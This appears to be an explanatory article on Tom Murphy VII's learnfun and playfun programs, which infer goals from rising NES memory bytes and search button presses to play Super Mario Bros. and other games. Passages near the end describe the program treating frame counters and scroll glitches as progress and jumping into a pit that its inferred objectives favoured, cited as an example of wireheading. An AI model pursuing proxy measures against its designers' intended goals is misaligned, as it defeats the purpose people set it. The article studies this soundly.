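# Learnfun and playfun: Tom Murphy VII's 2013 system for playing Nintendo games from memory

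## How learnfun infers a goal from a recording of human play

Learnfun and playfun are two programs that together play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s home video game console. Computer scientist Tom Murphy VII published them in April 2013. Learnfun takes a short recording of a person playing a game and finds numbers in the console's memory that tend to rise as play goes on. Playfun then searches for button presses that raise those numbers. Neither program contains a description of any particular game, and Murphy reported in the talk abstract *Learnfun and Playfun* that the method works on dozens of games without modification.

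Murphy described the programs in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), which came out on April Fools' Day at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference at Carnegie Mellon. Microsoft's *In search of the Ballmer Peak, and other results from SIGBOVIK 2024* (2024) says that the conference's papers "try to make up for lack of merit with excess of entertainment". In the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013* (2013), the organisers filed Murphy's paper under "Time Travel, Space Travel, and Other Fun Games for Children". Because of this setting, Murphy warned his audience that the work was "100% real", which it is. He released the source code, and he meant the paper mainly as a careful record that would let others repeat and extend the work.

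### The console and its memory

The NES has 2,048 bytes of working memory (RAM), and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. The controller has eight buttons, so one byte can record which ones the player is pressing. The console produces about 60 frames a second, and a game reads the controller once per frame.

Because memory was so scarce, programmers usually stored each important fact at a fixed address. In Super Mario Bros. the number of the current world is at 0x75F (programmers write addresses in hexadecimal), and Murphy puts the level within that world at 0x760. *SuperMarioBros Disassembly*, doppelganger and McFadden's annotated listing of the game's machine code, gives the same address for the world but labels 0x760 more exactly as an internal area number, with the level number that players see at 0x75C. Murphy also gives 0x757 for the count of lives, while the disassembly and Data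 Crystal's *Super Mario Bros./RAM map*, a wiki table of the game's addresses, both give 0x75A. His mistake doesn't affect learnfun, which is given no addresses and starts from 2,048 unlabelled bytes.

Murphy used FCEUX, an emulator, which is a program that imitates a console's hardware on an ordinary computer. Its emulation is deterministic, meaning that the same button presses from the same starting state always produce the same memory, frame by frame. A recording of play therefore needs to contain only the presses, at one byte per frame, and learnfun can recover the full contents of RAM at every frame by replaying them. The emulator can also save a copy of its complete state, called a savestate, including the processor's registers and the graphics chip, and later resume from that point. Savestates matter mainly to playfun, and they are the "time travel" in the paper's full title.

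Murphy's recording of Super Mario Bros. was about 4,000 frames long, a little over a minute. In an August 2013 README, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, he recommends recording a few thousand frames of play for a new game and says he tries to keep the play simple.

### Building an ordering

Murphy starts by assuming that winning always means some value goes up, such as the score, the position in the level, or the world number. But neither the level byte nor the world byte can represent Mario's progress alone. When he finishes World 1-4 and enters World 2-1, the level byte drops from 4 to 1 even though he has advanced. The world byte rises, but it doesn't change between 1-1 and 1-4, so it doesn't reflect progress within a world.

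The pair (world, level) can measure progress if pairs are ordered lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. The worlds are compared first, and the level counts only when the worlds are equal, so (1,4) comes before (2,1). The same ordering works for scores too large for one byte, which games store across several, and it can combine unrelated facts. One of Murphy's examples compares the world, then the level, then the screen within the world, and then Mario's horizontal position on that screen.

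In general, an ordering is a list of distinct memory addresses, L₁ to Lₖ, with the most important first. The lesser of two memory snapshots is the one with the smaller byte at the first listed address where they differ. If they hold the same byte at every listed address, they are equal under the ordering.

Learnfun has to find lists that fit the recording, and Murphy defines a good fit with three terms.

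- An ordering is *valid* if no snapshot in the sequence is greater than the next one. Comparing neighbours is enough, since if each snapshot is at most equal to its successor, the first is at most equal to the last.
- An ordering is *tight* if every address on the list does some work. For each address there must be at least one pair of neighbouring snapshots that match at all the earlier addresses and in which the byte at this address rises.
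- A tight valid ordering is *maximal* if no further address can go on the end of the list without spoiling one of the other two properties.

The empty list is valid because it treats all snapshots as equal, but it can't measure progress. Maximality rules it out whenever a byte could usefully be added. Tightness excludes bytes that don't help compare snapshots. A byte that never changes, for example, can go anywhere in a list without affecting any comparison, so without the tightness condition a maximal list would have to include every such byte.

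The algorithm starts with an empty list and adds one memory address at a time. At each step, it finds the pairs of neighbouring snapshots whose bytes match at every address already in the list. It then looks for unused addresses whose byte rises in at least one of those pairs and falls in none of them. It adds one of these candidates to the list at random and repeats the process until there are no candidates left.

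A tiny made-up case shows the steps. Suppose memory has four bytes and the recording has three snapshots.

| Snapshot | World | Level | Constant | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

When the list is empty, both pairs of neighbouring snapshots tie, so the first candidate added must not fall between either pair. This rules out the level, which falls between snapshots 2 and 3, and the countdown, which falls throughout. The constant never falls, but it fails the tightness test because it never rises either, so the world is the only candidate that can come first.

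Once the world is on the list, snapshots 2 and 3 no longer tie, so changes in other bytes between them don't matter, and the level may drop from 4 to 1 there. The only remaining tie is between snapshots 1 and 2, where the level rises from 3 to 4 and the countdown falls. The level therefore goes second and breaks that tie. Nothing can follow it, because adding the constant or the countdown would keep the ordering valid but not tight, with no ties left to break.

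An ordering of n snapshots can have at most n − 1 addresses, because every new address has to break at least one tie and the snapshots form only n − 1 neighbouring pairs.

### Slicing the recording

Running this algorithm once over the whole recording does not give a usable goal. The random choice may land on a byte such as the high byte of the score, which goes up once and then stays the same. Validity is also hard to satisfy over thousands of consecutive frames. Mario's horizontal position is an excellent sign of progress, but a player sometimes steps back to get around an obstacle, and a single step back in a tied pair disqualifies the byte. The opening of a game is even worse because memory then holds start-up values that have no bearing on later play, so learnfun skips everything before the player's first button press.

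Murphy printed one ordering that learnfun derived from the whole Super Mario Bros. recording, and published memory maps make it possible to decode its 43 addresses. The first holds half of a pointer to the current level's layout, and eighteen lie in the region that Data Crystal lists as the level's current tiles. The number of lives is 32nd, the area number is 33rd, and three digits of the high score are near the end. The world number is absent, probably because of the tightness condition. Mario reaches World 1-2 only around frame 3,100, so the world number very likely never rises in the recording.

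Much of this is bookkeeping data that happened to increase, and the result did not impress Murphy. For long stretches, all the snapshots tie. The smooth increases occur between levels, when the game ignores the controller, and he suspected they were timers. To his surprise, every ordering from the whole recording produced the same curve, even though the addresses differed. He guessed that the orderings were permutations of bytes that all change on the same frames. If he was right, running the algorithm again on the full recording adds little.

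Murphy's solution was to run the algorithm many times on different selections of snapshots. Learnfun makes 50 orderings from the whole recording and three from each consecutive tenth of it. It then takes snapshots 100 frames apart, starting from each of frames 0 to 9, and repeats this with spacings of 250 and 1,000 frames.

Orderings from tenths of the recording can pick up a goal that applies only for a while, such as the one in a swimming level or a minigame, but they may not work outside that part of the recording. In Super Mario Bros., many of them rise within a level and then drop back to zero when Mario reaches World 1-2. Widely spaced snapshots miss brief setbacks, such as Mario stepping back and recovering within 100 frames, so their orderings can include bytes that climb slowly over the whole recording. These orderings are noisy from one frame to the next. Murphy thought the 100-frame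 spacing gave the best objectives, though he was relying on his intuition about what a good one looks like. The 1,000-frame spacing leaves about four snapshots from a 4,000-frame recording, which limits each ordering to about three addresses, and many bytes must pass such a weak test by accident.

Murphy disliked having to choose these numbers and called arbitrary constants the enemy of elegance. He chose them by looking at graphs of the objectives before he had watched the system play, and did not tune them afterwards.

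### Value fractions and weights

Slicing the recording gives learnfun many objectives of varying quality, each a lexicographic ordering. An ordering that is valid on its own slice may go up and down elsewhere, so learnfun checks each objective against the entire recording and gives it a weight.

For this it needs a way to express how high a snapshot stands under a given objective. It collects every list of values that the objective's addresses held at any point in the recording, sorts these lists lexicographically and removes duplicates. Call the result V. To place a snapshot M, learnfun finds the first entry in V that is at least as large as M's own values. If that entry has position i, counting from 0, the value fraction is

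VF(M) = i / |V|,

where |V| is the number of entries. The lowest state in the recording gets 0, and the highest gets a little less than 1. A state beyond anything in the recording, which playfun may well reach, gets exactly 1.

Murphy's ideal objective starts at its lowest value, ends at its highest and climbs steadily in between. To measure how near an objective comes to that, he added up the change in value fraction from each snapshot to the next:

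(VF(M₂) − VF(M₁)) + (VF(M₃) − VF(M₂)) + … + (VF(Mₙ) − VF(Mₙ₋₁)).

Every term apart from the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, and what remains is

weight = VF(Mₙ) − VF(M₁).

In the toy example, the objective (world, level) has value fractions 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so its weight is 2/3. With more distinct values, the weight of an objective that climbs all the way gets closer to 1. The countdown, treated as an objective, would have the fractions 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and a weight of −2/3. Learnfun sets negative weights to zero, which disables those objectives. Murphy's code originally had a mistake in the sum used to calculate the weights, and he found that correcting it improved the play enormously.

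Because of the cancellation, an objective's weight depends only on its values at the start and end of the recording. An objective with the fractions 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 gets the same weight as one with 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, although only the first climbs steadily. If an objective resets with every new level, its weight reflects only how far the player had got in the last level when the recording ended. Murphy saw the problem and suggested measuring how far an objective strays from a straight line instead.

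Murphy also had doubts about the value fraction. It ignores the size of a change, so a jump from 1 to 10 counts the same as a step from 10 to 11 if no values between 1 and 10 appear in the recording. Removing duplicates also discards how long a value lasted, so the sequence 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 11 produces the same scale as 0, 1, 10, 11.

Learnfun writes the objectives and their weights to one file. It saves the player's button presses, cut into ten-frame blocks called motifs, in a second file, and playfun uses these motifs to build its own moves.

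### What rising bytes leave out

A goal of this kind can use only values that the memory stores as unsigned numbers and that rise as the player progresses. It therefore can't express the aim of a fighting game such as The Karate Kid, which is to lower the opponent's health. It also misorders signed numbers, because it compares bytes as unsigned. Data Crystal lists Mario's vertical velocity as a signed byte that is positive while he falls. In the usual encoding, −4 is stored as 252, so the comparison ranks a rising Mario far above a falling one.

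Learnfun also ignores the picture and sound, the only information a human player has, and does not read the console's separate graphics memory. Murphy believed that some cartridges contain extra memory, and joked that a game's developers could have defeated his method by storing the important data there.

The most awkward limitation is that some bytes go up no matter what the player does. Super Mario Bros. keeps a frame counter at address 0x09, and doppelganger and McFadden also identify bytes that track the position in the music. A one-byte counter wraps to 0 every 256 frames, so it can't come first in an ordering over a long run of consecutive frames. It can still come later in the ordering, where it must not decrease only in the few pairs of frames that tie on every earlier byte. An objective that includes such a byte registers progress even while Mario stands still.

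On a forum for tool-assisted speedruns (fast playthroughs built frame by frame in an emulator), Patashu proposed in *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher* that the program should notice which values rise regardless of what the player does and gradually reduce their weight. Patashu also noted that such a counter might stop while the character is dying, which would make it the byte to watch, but the program could not learn this from a recording with few deaths.

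Learnfun assumes that later moments in the recording are better than earlier ones. Many methods for scoring a robot's progress on a task still make this assumption, treating later states in a successful demonstration as nearer to completion, according to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026). Some of the newer methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) train on demonstrations with some stretches repeated or reversed, so that the target score sometimes falls and the model learns to recognize setbacks. Learnfun has no comparable way to handle setbacks, so if the player loses a life halfway through, it still looks for bytes that rose during the loss.

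Murphy's preferred extension was to let each address in an ordering have its own rule of comparison. One byte might count as better when it rises, another when it falls, and a third might be read as a signed number. Learnfun could then use an opponent's health as a measure of progress. He thought this was a great avenue, but he worried about overfitting, meaning rules that match the recording by coincidence and fail in later play. He observed that with enough rules to choose from, most short sequences can be explained somehow. The toy example supports his concern. If falling bytes are allowed, the countdown can come first on the list, where it breaks both ties and leaves none for the world or the level to break. The resulting ordering is valid, tight and maximal, but it measures only the passing of time. The game clock in Super Mario Bros. is a countdown of this kind.

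Murphy also wondered whether the system could work without a human recording. Playfun would press buttons at random to see which bytes of memory it could increase, learnfun would fit orderings to the resulting memories, and the two would repeat the cycle. He expected the start to be difficult, because playfun would first have to get through the game's initialisation, title screen and menus by pressing random buttons.

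## How playfun searches for button presses

Playfun takes the game, learnfun's weighted objectives and the motifs, and builds a list of button presses that the emulator can replay. To choose the presses, it only needs to advance the game one frame with a given input, read the 2,048 bytes of memory, and return to a savestate. Murphy developed the search by building simple versions, watching Mario fail and fixing what had gone wrong, so most parts of the final version are there to fix a particular failure.

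### From single frames to kept futures

The first version of playfun tried all 256 combinations of the eight buttons on every frame. It compared memory before and after each one, added up the weights of the objectives that had risen, and kept the combination with the highest sum. At best, Mario twitched in place. One frame of input rarely changes the player's progress by the next frame, so the scores gave the program almost no basis for choosing between combinations. Trying every longer sequence is infeasible, because there are 256ⁿ possible sequences of n frames.

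Most of those sequences also look nothing like real play. People almost never press left and right together, and they hold the jump button for 10 to 20 frames at a time. Murphy therefore used motifs, the ten-frame blocks that learnfun cuts from the human recording, and weighted each by how often it occurs there. Ten frames last about a sixth of a second, close to the fastest a person changes buttons, though he admitted that the choice of ten frames was mostly arbitrary. Motifs brought one of the biggest immediate improvements in the project.

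Picking the best-scoring motif each time still worked little better than playing motifs at random. Mario could not clear tall pipes, because a jump that high needs the button held for 40 to 50 frames, or four to five suitable motifs in a row. He also avoided danger only by luck. Death in Super Mario Bros. usually becomes certain some frames before it happens. If Mario runs too close to a Goomba, a small walking enemy, he can no longer stop or jump in time, and if his jump is too short to cross a pit, nothing can save him. Even death hardly affects the objectives at first, because memory changes little until the game puts Mario back at a checkpoint.

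Playfun therefore had to judge a move by what could follow it. In the next version, it tried a candidate move, ran several random sequences of motifs, each 300 to 500 frames long, from the resulting state, and scored the move by the worst result. Mario now jumped cleanly over Goombas. But he hesitated in front of medium-sized pits, and scoring moves only by their worst outcome doesn't reward leaving the start of the level. Murphy added a second batch of random sequences and took the best result from those, which worked fairly well.

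He came to think that both halves were flawed. The worst sequence doesn't matter if the program has a better one, because it can play that instead. The best sequence matters only if the program can find it again, and this version threw its random sequences away after scoring them. He fixed this by making playfun keep a set of candidate sequences, called futures, from one decision to the next. Since the emulator is deterministic, a future that went well in a test will go equally well when playfun plays it for real from the same state.

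### One round of the search

Playfun keeps 40 futures and first fills them with motifs drawn at random according to their weights. Each future has its own target length between 50 and 800 frames (just under a second to about 13 seconds). When a future falls short of its target, playfun adds more motifs to the end.

At the start of each round, playfun cuts the first ten frames off every future. These ten-frame pieces are the candidate moves. Playfun removes duplicates and adds random motifs to bring the number back up to 40. For each candidate, it returns to the present moment, plays the ten frames, and tries each of the 40 shortened futures from there. It scores each of the 1,600 combinations by comparing the final memory with the memory at the start of the round. It then adds the best move to the list and begins the next round ten frames later. If that move came from a strong future, the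 rest of that future is still in the set, so playfun can continue along it.

A table with made-up scores shows how playfun uses these results. Mario stands at the edge of a pit, and playfun has two candidate moves and three futures to consider.

| Move | Future: keep holding jump | Future: let go of jump | Future: stand still | Optimistic score | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | +8 | −9 | −2 | 8 | −3 |
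| Wait | +2 | −4 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| **Total for the future** | +10 | −13 | −1 | | |

Playfun gives each move an optimistic score, which counts only the futures in which the objectives go up. Murphy gives no exact formula, so the table adds the positive entries. Jumping scores 8 and waiting scores 3. Including the negative entries would favour waiting, because it would penalise the jump for a future that playfun can avoid.

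Playfun rates each future by adding up all its scores, including the negative ones, across every candidate move. It will reuse a future after moves it has not yet chosen, so a good future should turn out well whatever move comes immediately before it. In the table, letting go of jump has the worst total, so playfun would discard it first.

At the end of the round, playfun drops the five futures with the worst totals and replaces another seven poor ones with mutated copies of the best. A mutant keeps the first half of the best future and gets a new random ending. One time in seven, playfun also swaps every button for its opposite: left for right, up for down, A for B, and start for select. This occasionally produces a very different future, which may help when Mario needs to turn around. Having several copies also protects a good future, because playfun keeps adding random motifs to the end,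 and a bad addition could ruin a single copy.

Playfun also changes the motif weights as it plays. When the committed move matches a motif, that motif gains weight if the game seems to be progressing and loses weight if it doesn't. Playfun judges progress by applying learnfun's value fraction to memories sampled during its own play. Murphy wanted playfun to learn habits that differ from the human's, since people hesitate before obstacles more than a program needs to. But frame counters make waiting look like progress, and at times the "press nothing" motif gained so much weight that all the futures consisted of it. Murphy limited the weights and made five of the 40 futures ignore them. He later thought the reweighting was probably unnecessary.

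### Backtracking

The main loop commits ten frames of button presses per round and never changes them. Murphy added backtracking because Mario kept getting stuck on a ledge of coins in World 1-2. At regular intervals, playfun returns to a savestate, typically from several hundred frames earlier, and searches for a better sequence of button presses than the one it has used since. It creates replacement sequences in four ways.

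- *Random* replacements are new sequences of the same length.
- *Opposites* take random stretches of the old sequence and swap the buttons for their opposites, reverse the order of the presses, or both.
- *Ablation* blanks out buttons at random, which can remove jumps that only slow Mario down.
- *Chop* cuts out random stretches and continues for as long as the last cut was an improvement. It can shorten the recording, although an objective that includes a frame counter will favour the longer version.

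To compare the replacements with the original, playfun needs a score for a whole stretch of play. At each step, it adds the weights of the objectives that rose and subtracts the weights of those that fell. Adding these results over the whole stretch gives its gain, G, which Murphy writes as an integral. He found that this worked better than comparing only the first and last states when they are many frames apart. Playfun also compares the old end state directly with the new one, again subtracting the weights of the objectives that are lower from the weights of those that are higher. Call that result D. A replacement must meet three conditions:

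1. G(new) ≥ G(old)
2. G(new) > 0
3. D > 0

Its score is then

G(new) − G(old) + D,

which is always positive. If the old stretch has a gain of 12, the new one has a gain of 15 and D is 2, the replacement scores 5.

The third condition is needed because G counts how often an objective rises and falls but does not measure the size of each change. If an objective rises slightly on each of nine frames and then drops below its starting value on the tenth, it still adds eight times its weight to G, whereas D can reflect the overall loss.

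Playfun tests the roughly 220 best replacements and the original stretch against its current futures, just as it tests ordinary moves. If the original wins, playfun keeps it. Murphy therefore saw only two drawbacks to backtracking: it takes time, and it can make play worse if the objectives are bad.

Murphy also measured what fraction of the possible replacements met the three conditions, and called this the improvability of a state. States above 30% tended to be bad, with Mario stuck or close to death, while better states were often below 5%. Playfun does not use this measure, but he suggested that a later version could go further back until improvability started to drop, and backtrack repeatedly at difficult places.

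### Running cost

A rough estimate shows why the search is slow. If the lengths of the futures spread evenly between 50 and 800 frames, they average 425. Emulating one frame takes about 500 microseconds, so a round costs about

40 moves × 40 futures × 425 frames × 0.0005 seconds = 340 seconds

of processor time, and it yields only ten frames of play. A thousand frames require 100 rounds, or 34,000 seconds, which is about 47 minutes if twelve processes share the work perfectly. Murphy reports about an hour per 1,000 frames on a high-end desktop computer. Since 1,000 frames are only 16 seconds of play, the program runs more than 200 times slower than the game. The estimate leaves out backtracking, which adds work, and caching, which saves some.

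Playfun caches the result of each emulated frame, so that it can look the result up if the same input occurs again in the same state. This happens often, because many futures begin alike and the game sometimes ignores buttons. While Mario is in the air, for example, pressing jump usually makes no difference, so different presses can lead to the same state. Storing results makes an ordinary step about 13% slower, but a lookup takes almost no time.

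The emulator cannot run on several processor threads at once, so Murphy wrote a parallel mode called MARIONET, in which a master program hands out work to helper programs that each run their own emulator. The helpers cannot share their caches, but with twelve of them on a six-core processor, the speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processes. This made 40 futures practical.

### Constants, motifs and the simulator

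The search depends on many numbers that Murphy set by hand, and he called each one "a scarlet letter of personal shame". The length of the futures bothered him most. A future must continue past Mario's death animation to the point where the game puts him back, because the objectives don't show much of a loss until then. If every future ends too early, a fatal move looks harmless. The right length depends on the game, so choosing it requires knowledge of the game that a general method is supposed to do without. Murphy had no good way to compute the length unless a person also recorded a death, which would make learnfun's output more complicated.

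Using more futures always seemed to improve play, but the running time grows with the square of their number, because playfun uses the futures both to supply moves and to test them. Going from 40 futures to 80 would make the search take about four times as long. Murphy proposed adjusting the number during play, since playfun otherwise does as much work between levels, when button presses have no effect, as it does in a difficult situation. He also suggested arranging the futures as a tree, so that playfun would emulate a shared beginning only once and could explore more endings in the same time.

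Motifs keep the search close to what the human pressed. Swapping or blanking out buttons creates some new patterns, but playfun cannot turn a useful sequence of its own into a motif. Murphy thought a Markov model would be better. It would estimate the next press from the ones just before it, and playfun could update it after any sequence. He also wanted to address the start button, which enters the motifs if the player needs it to get through a menu. Playfun then sometimes pauses in the middle of a game, and in the platform game Bubble Bobble it used pauses to get through bad futures until a better one appeared. Playfun might get the same effect if it could skip a turn, discarding the next ten frames of its futures without pressing anything.

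It isn't clear how much of this search procedure the method needs. Murphy spent a long time tuning the search before he found the mistake in the objective weights. The improvement after he fixed it led him to believe that a simpler search might work and that finding and weighting good objectives deserved more attention.

Playfun also requires a perfect simulator. It simulates each move up to 40 times before committing to it, and the real game then behaves exactly as it did in the simulation. This method could not work on an ordinary console with no savestates, or in a game where the same presses from the same state could have different results.

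### Other ways to play

*Classical Planning with Simulators* (Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner, 2015) describes a similar setup for the Atari 2600, an older console with 128 bytes of RAM, in which a planner treats memory as unlabelled bytes and tries out actions in an emulator. But its search method, IW(1), uses the bytes to find new states. It explores outwards from the current state and keeps a state only if at least one byte has a value it has not had before in the search. With 128 bytes, 256 possible values and 18 actions, it generates at most 128 × 256 × 18 = 589,824 states, while an unrestricted search grows exponentially with depth. The planner then uses the game's own score to choose an action, whereas playfun has to rely on the objectives that learnfun inferred.

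Lipovetzky and colleagues allowed up to 150,000 new frames of emulation per decision, with one decision every five frames of play. By the estimate above, playfun emulates 680,000 frames for every ten it plays, more than twice as many per frame of play. IW(1) usually looked 350 to 1,500 frames ahead. It scored higher than UCT in 31 of 54 games and lower in 19. UCT, then the leading planning method, samples random continuations and returns more often to the promising ones.

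The game Freeway shows why searching for new states can help. The player guides a chicken across a ten-lane road and scores only when it reaches the other side. In these tests, UCT had to move the chicken up at least 240 times to score, which random exploration almost never does. IW(1) got the chicken across and had the best result of any method compared. Playfun's futures also begin as random sequences, though ten-frame motifs would reduce those 240 choices to about 24. Frame counters cause less trouble for IW(1) than for playfun, because each value of a counter is new only once in a search.

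Later planners relied less on the console's memory. In *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*, Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018) described a planner that looks for novelty in the screen image and needs only half a second per decision. In *Width-based Lookaheads with Learnt Base Policies and Heuristics Over the Atari-2600 Benchmark*, O'Toole, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) added neural networks that learn which actions to try and how promising a state is. Both planners still search in a simulator. O'Toole and colleagues contrast this with MuZero, which learns its own model of a game by playing and searches in that.

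Newer benchmarks often give general AI models neither the game's memory nor a chance to rehearse. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) gave models only the screen and a short description of the controls and goals. The best models of the time completed 0.48% of ten games from the 1990s, and 1.6% of a smaller set that paused while they chose an action.

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for 20 Atari games, again pausing the game while the models thought. Each model saw the current frame and a few earlier clips, chose up to ten actions, and could not go back. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked highest among the general models, although their makers have since released newer ones. Programs trained on a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games where they were available. The models had particular difficulty with motion, and answered 47%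 to 74% of the motion questions correctly in a separate test on short clips. Playfun doesn't need to judge where a Goomba is heading, because it can run the emulator forward and measure what happens to the objectives.

*SPEEDRUNBENCH*, a recent benchmark by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, includes a task much closer to playfun's. In it, AI models try to finish games as quickly as possible. When the models played from the screen, Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue fastest, in 160,021 frames. The human record is about 40,435. In another version, models edited a complete list of button presses and replayed it from the beginning. They didn't see the screen and learned only at what point the replay reached the goal.

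On the first level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game, eight of eleven models found their own route this way and finished in 1,844 to 2,405 frames. When Fujinuma and colleagues gave the models a slow run of 9,498 frames to improve, none got it below 8,412, apparently because they kept to the route they were given. Playfun's backtracking may have a similar problem, since three of its four kinds of replacement are edits of the stretch it is trying to improve. In Fujinuma and colleagues' tests, the number of replays allowed per turn affected the results more than the choice of model.

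## Super Mario Bros., the game the system was tuned on

Murphy developed both programs on Super Mario Bros. and watched them play it more than any other game. The final version cleared World 1-1 every time. It also cleared World 1-2 every time, though Murphy had tried it on that level only about three times. It had limited success in World 1-3, where Mario jumped to his death too often and ran out of lives.

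The 4,000-frame training recording covers all of 1-1 and about the first 15 seconds of 1-2. Playfun finished 1-2, going well beyond the part it had been shown, with objectives that learnfun had fitted mostly to 1-1. One member of the speedrunning forum wanted to see learnfun trained on a record run of the whole game, which takes under five minutes. Patashu doubted that this would work better than any other good play, because learnfun takes only the rising bytes and the typical button presses from a recording.

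World 1-1 suits the method, and even early versions of playfun beat it easily. Mario progresses almost entirely by moving right and never has to backtrack, so the bytes that track his position rise through most of the level. Most of the motifs amount to holding right, or right and jump, which is also what the level requires. The obstacles are Goombas, pipes and pits. The highest jumps take less than a second, and a mistake usually kills Mario within a few seconds, which playfun's longer futures easily cover.

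### The coin ledge

World 1-2 has a difficult stretch that begins with a low overhang, where enemies come out just as Mario arrives. He has little room to jump over them, so random button presses usually kill him. Playfun sometimes got through by having Mario wait, and sometimes by having him kick turtles into the enemies. It could also time a jump so that he hit his head on the ceiling and landed on a turtle. Murphy enjoyed the variety and thought the overhang was a good test of the search's short-range tactics.

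Right after the overhang is a ledge with four coins on it, which ends at a wall. Mario can jump up and take the coins, but then he has to turn around, drop off the ledge and continue underneath. Most early versions of playfun got him onto the ledge, where he jumped against the wall until the game's timer ran out. Murphy said in his first video, which the games site Destructoid quoted, that Mario "loves this little spot right here, which is a dead end."

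Mario went up for the coins because they add to the score, which Murphy believed was part of many, perhaps all, of the orderings. He never checked, because he didn't want to be tempted to fit learnfun to one game. The lower route also looked worse in the short term because of the enemies there.

Mario could collect the coins only once, so they don't explain why he stayed. Murphy blamed a bug in the game that lets the screen scroll slightly when Mario isn't getting anywhere. Playfun treated these small scrolls as progress, along with changes in the frame counter and the position in the music, so staying on the ledge always brought a small gain. To leave, Mario had to move left first, and the benefit came only once he was running right again below. Programmers call such a place a local maximum, where every small change looks like a loss although a much better state is available further away.

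Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of processor time on this problem. When he added backtracking, he especially hoped that swapping left and right would make Mario walk off the ledge and find the way below clear. He justified the swap as a general technique, since left and right are opposites in most NES games, but admitted this may have been a rationalization because he was "getting desperate".

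Backtracking did not get Mario off the ledge, probably because playfun evaluates a replacement by the same objectives that favored the ledge. A replacement that turned Mario around would have had to end in a state that ranked above the old one, possibly within only a few hundred frames. If it ended while Mario was still making his way back, it would rank below standing on the ledge.

Some older versions got past this spot, probably by luck, but then Mario got stuck at a small pit or jumped straight into an enemy. Most approaches that worked well elsewhere failed badly here.

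### The mistake in the weights

Before a trip, Murphy left playfun running with 50 futures instead of the usual 40, and with many extra candidates for backtracking. In about a thousand hours of processor time, Mario reached the ledge, took the coins and ran out of time. Mario then lost all his lives, and playfun started the game again and got back to the same ledge.

Meanwhile, Murphy had begun writing the paper on an airplane. While describing how learnfun weights its objectives, he noticed that the code looked wrong. The sum of an objective's changes should equal its final value fraction minus its first, but the code started adding one step too early. It treated the value before the first frame as 0, so it counted the objective's entire starting value as the first change.

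Take an objective that falls from 0.75 on the first frame to 0.5 on the last. The old code calculated

(0.75 − 0) + (0.5 − 0.75) = 0.5,

while the correct sum is

0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25,

which learnfun then sets to zero. The old code gave a substantial weight to an objective that had gone down while the person was playing well.

The starting value always cancels out of the old sum, so the faulty weight was the objective's final value. Some made-up cases show which objectives this affected.

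| Objective | First frame | Last frame | Old weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs throughout | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ends where it began | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Falls part of the way | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Falls to its lowest value | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Good objectives kept the right weight, and Mario still ran to the right and beat World 1-1, which may be why the mistake was so hard to notice. But playfun also rewarded increases in objectives that had stayed level or fallen during the human's play, and it gave some of these as much weight as the good ones.

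With the weights corrected, Mario jumped up to the ledge, took all the coins and jumped back down almost immediately. He finished World 1-2 on the first try. The correction had removed whatever kept him on the ledge after he took the coins, without making them less attractive, but Murphy doesn't identify which objectives were responsible.

Murphy called the result a huge breakthrough, and it convinced him that the objectives needed work more than the search did. The evidence for this is fairly good, although it comes from only a few runs. Mario had failed to get past the ledge after a thousand hours of searching with 50 futures, and a one-line correction to the weights got him past it. These runs don't show that a simpler search would have done as well, because Murphy never tried one with the corrected weights. The conference deadline was close, so he used the remaining processor time to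 run the existing version on other games.

### A stomp from below and a jump into a pit

Playfun also found moves that few people would try. In one run, Mario bounces off a Goomba towards a platform, but he is moving too slowly to reach it, and a second Goomba is directly above him. Touching a Goomba from below normally hurts Mario, but the game counts a collision as a stomp whenever he is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. Mario reaches the top of his jump just before the second Goomba touches him, so he is already falling when they collide. The game treats this as a stomp and bounces him upwards again, high enough to get onto the platform.

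Playfun can use this rule without being given it, because it only has to come across the right presses once in the emulator. In the thread that Patashu started, a forum moderator recognized the trick as the "reverse stomp" and also spotted a wall jump in the video. Under Going To Maine's post on the community site MetaFilter, *l2p, AI* (2013), one commenter thought a very skilled player could sometimes manage the stomp, but that it would usually be too risky to be worth trying.

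The other memorable moment came right after Mario first finished World 1-2 cleanly, when he entered World 1-3 and immediately jumped into the first pit, which Murphy considered trivial. Murphy believed this was the best future playfun had found, because dying so early in the level only sent Mario back one screen, he thought the objectives did not include the number of lives, and the other futures were probably making little progress. World 1-3 requires a lot of jumping, so he thought the level probably needed more futures.

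Murphy was not quite right about the lives, because the ordering he printed includes them. But they affect a comparison only when the 31 bytes before them are all equal, so losing a life would rarely matter much, and his explanation mostly holds. He may have missed the lives byte because he had the wrong address for it.

In *Wireheading :)*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one commenter used the pit jump as an example of an action that was good by the objectives learnfun had inferred but not by human ones. The commenter added that the stomp satisfies both. The search that found the stomp had no way to distinguish between the two cases.

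This reading depends on Murphy's explanation, and the search may have caused the problem instead. A short future that ends while Mario is still falling into the pit may raise the objectives, and so favour the jump. Or none of the 40 futures may have contained a good way across. More futures, or longer ones, might then have solved the problem without any change to the objectives. The scores of the futures at that moment would help settle this, but Murphy did not publish them.

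### How strong the evidence is

Three successes in World 1-2 are too few to show how reliably the program clears the level. A program that cleared it 70% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about one time in three. The numbers are small because the search is slow. Murphy gives no count for World 1-1 and no figures for how far Mario got in 1-3.

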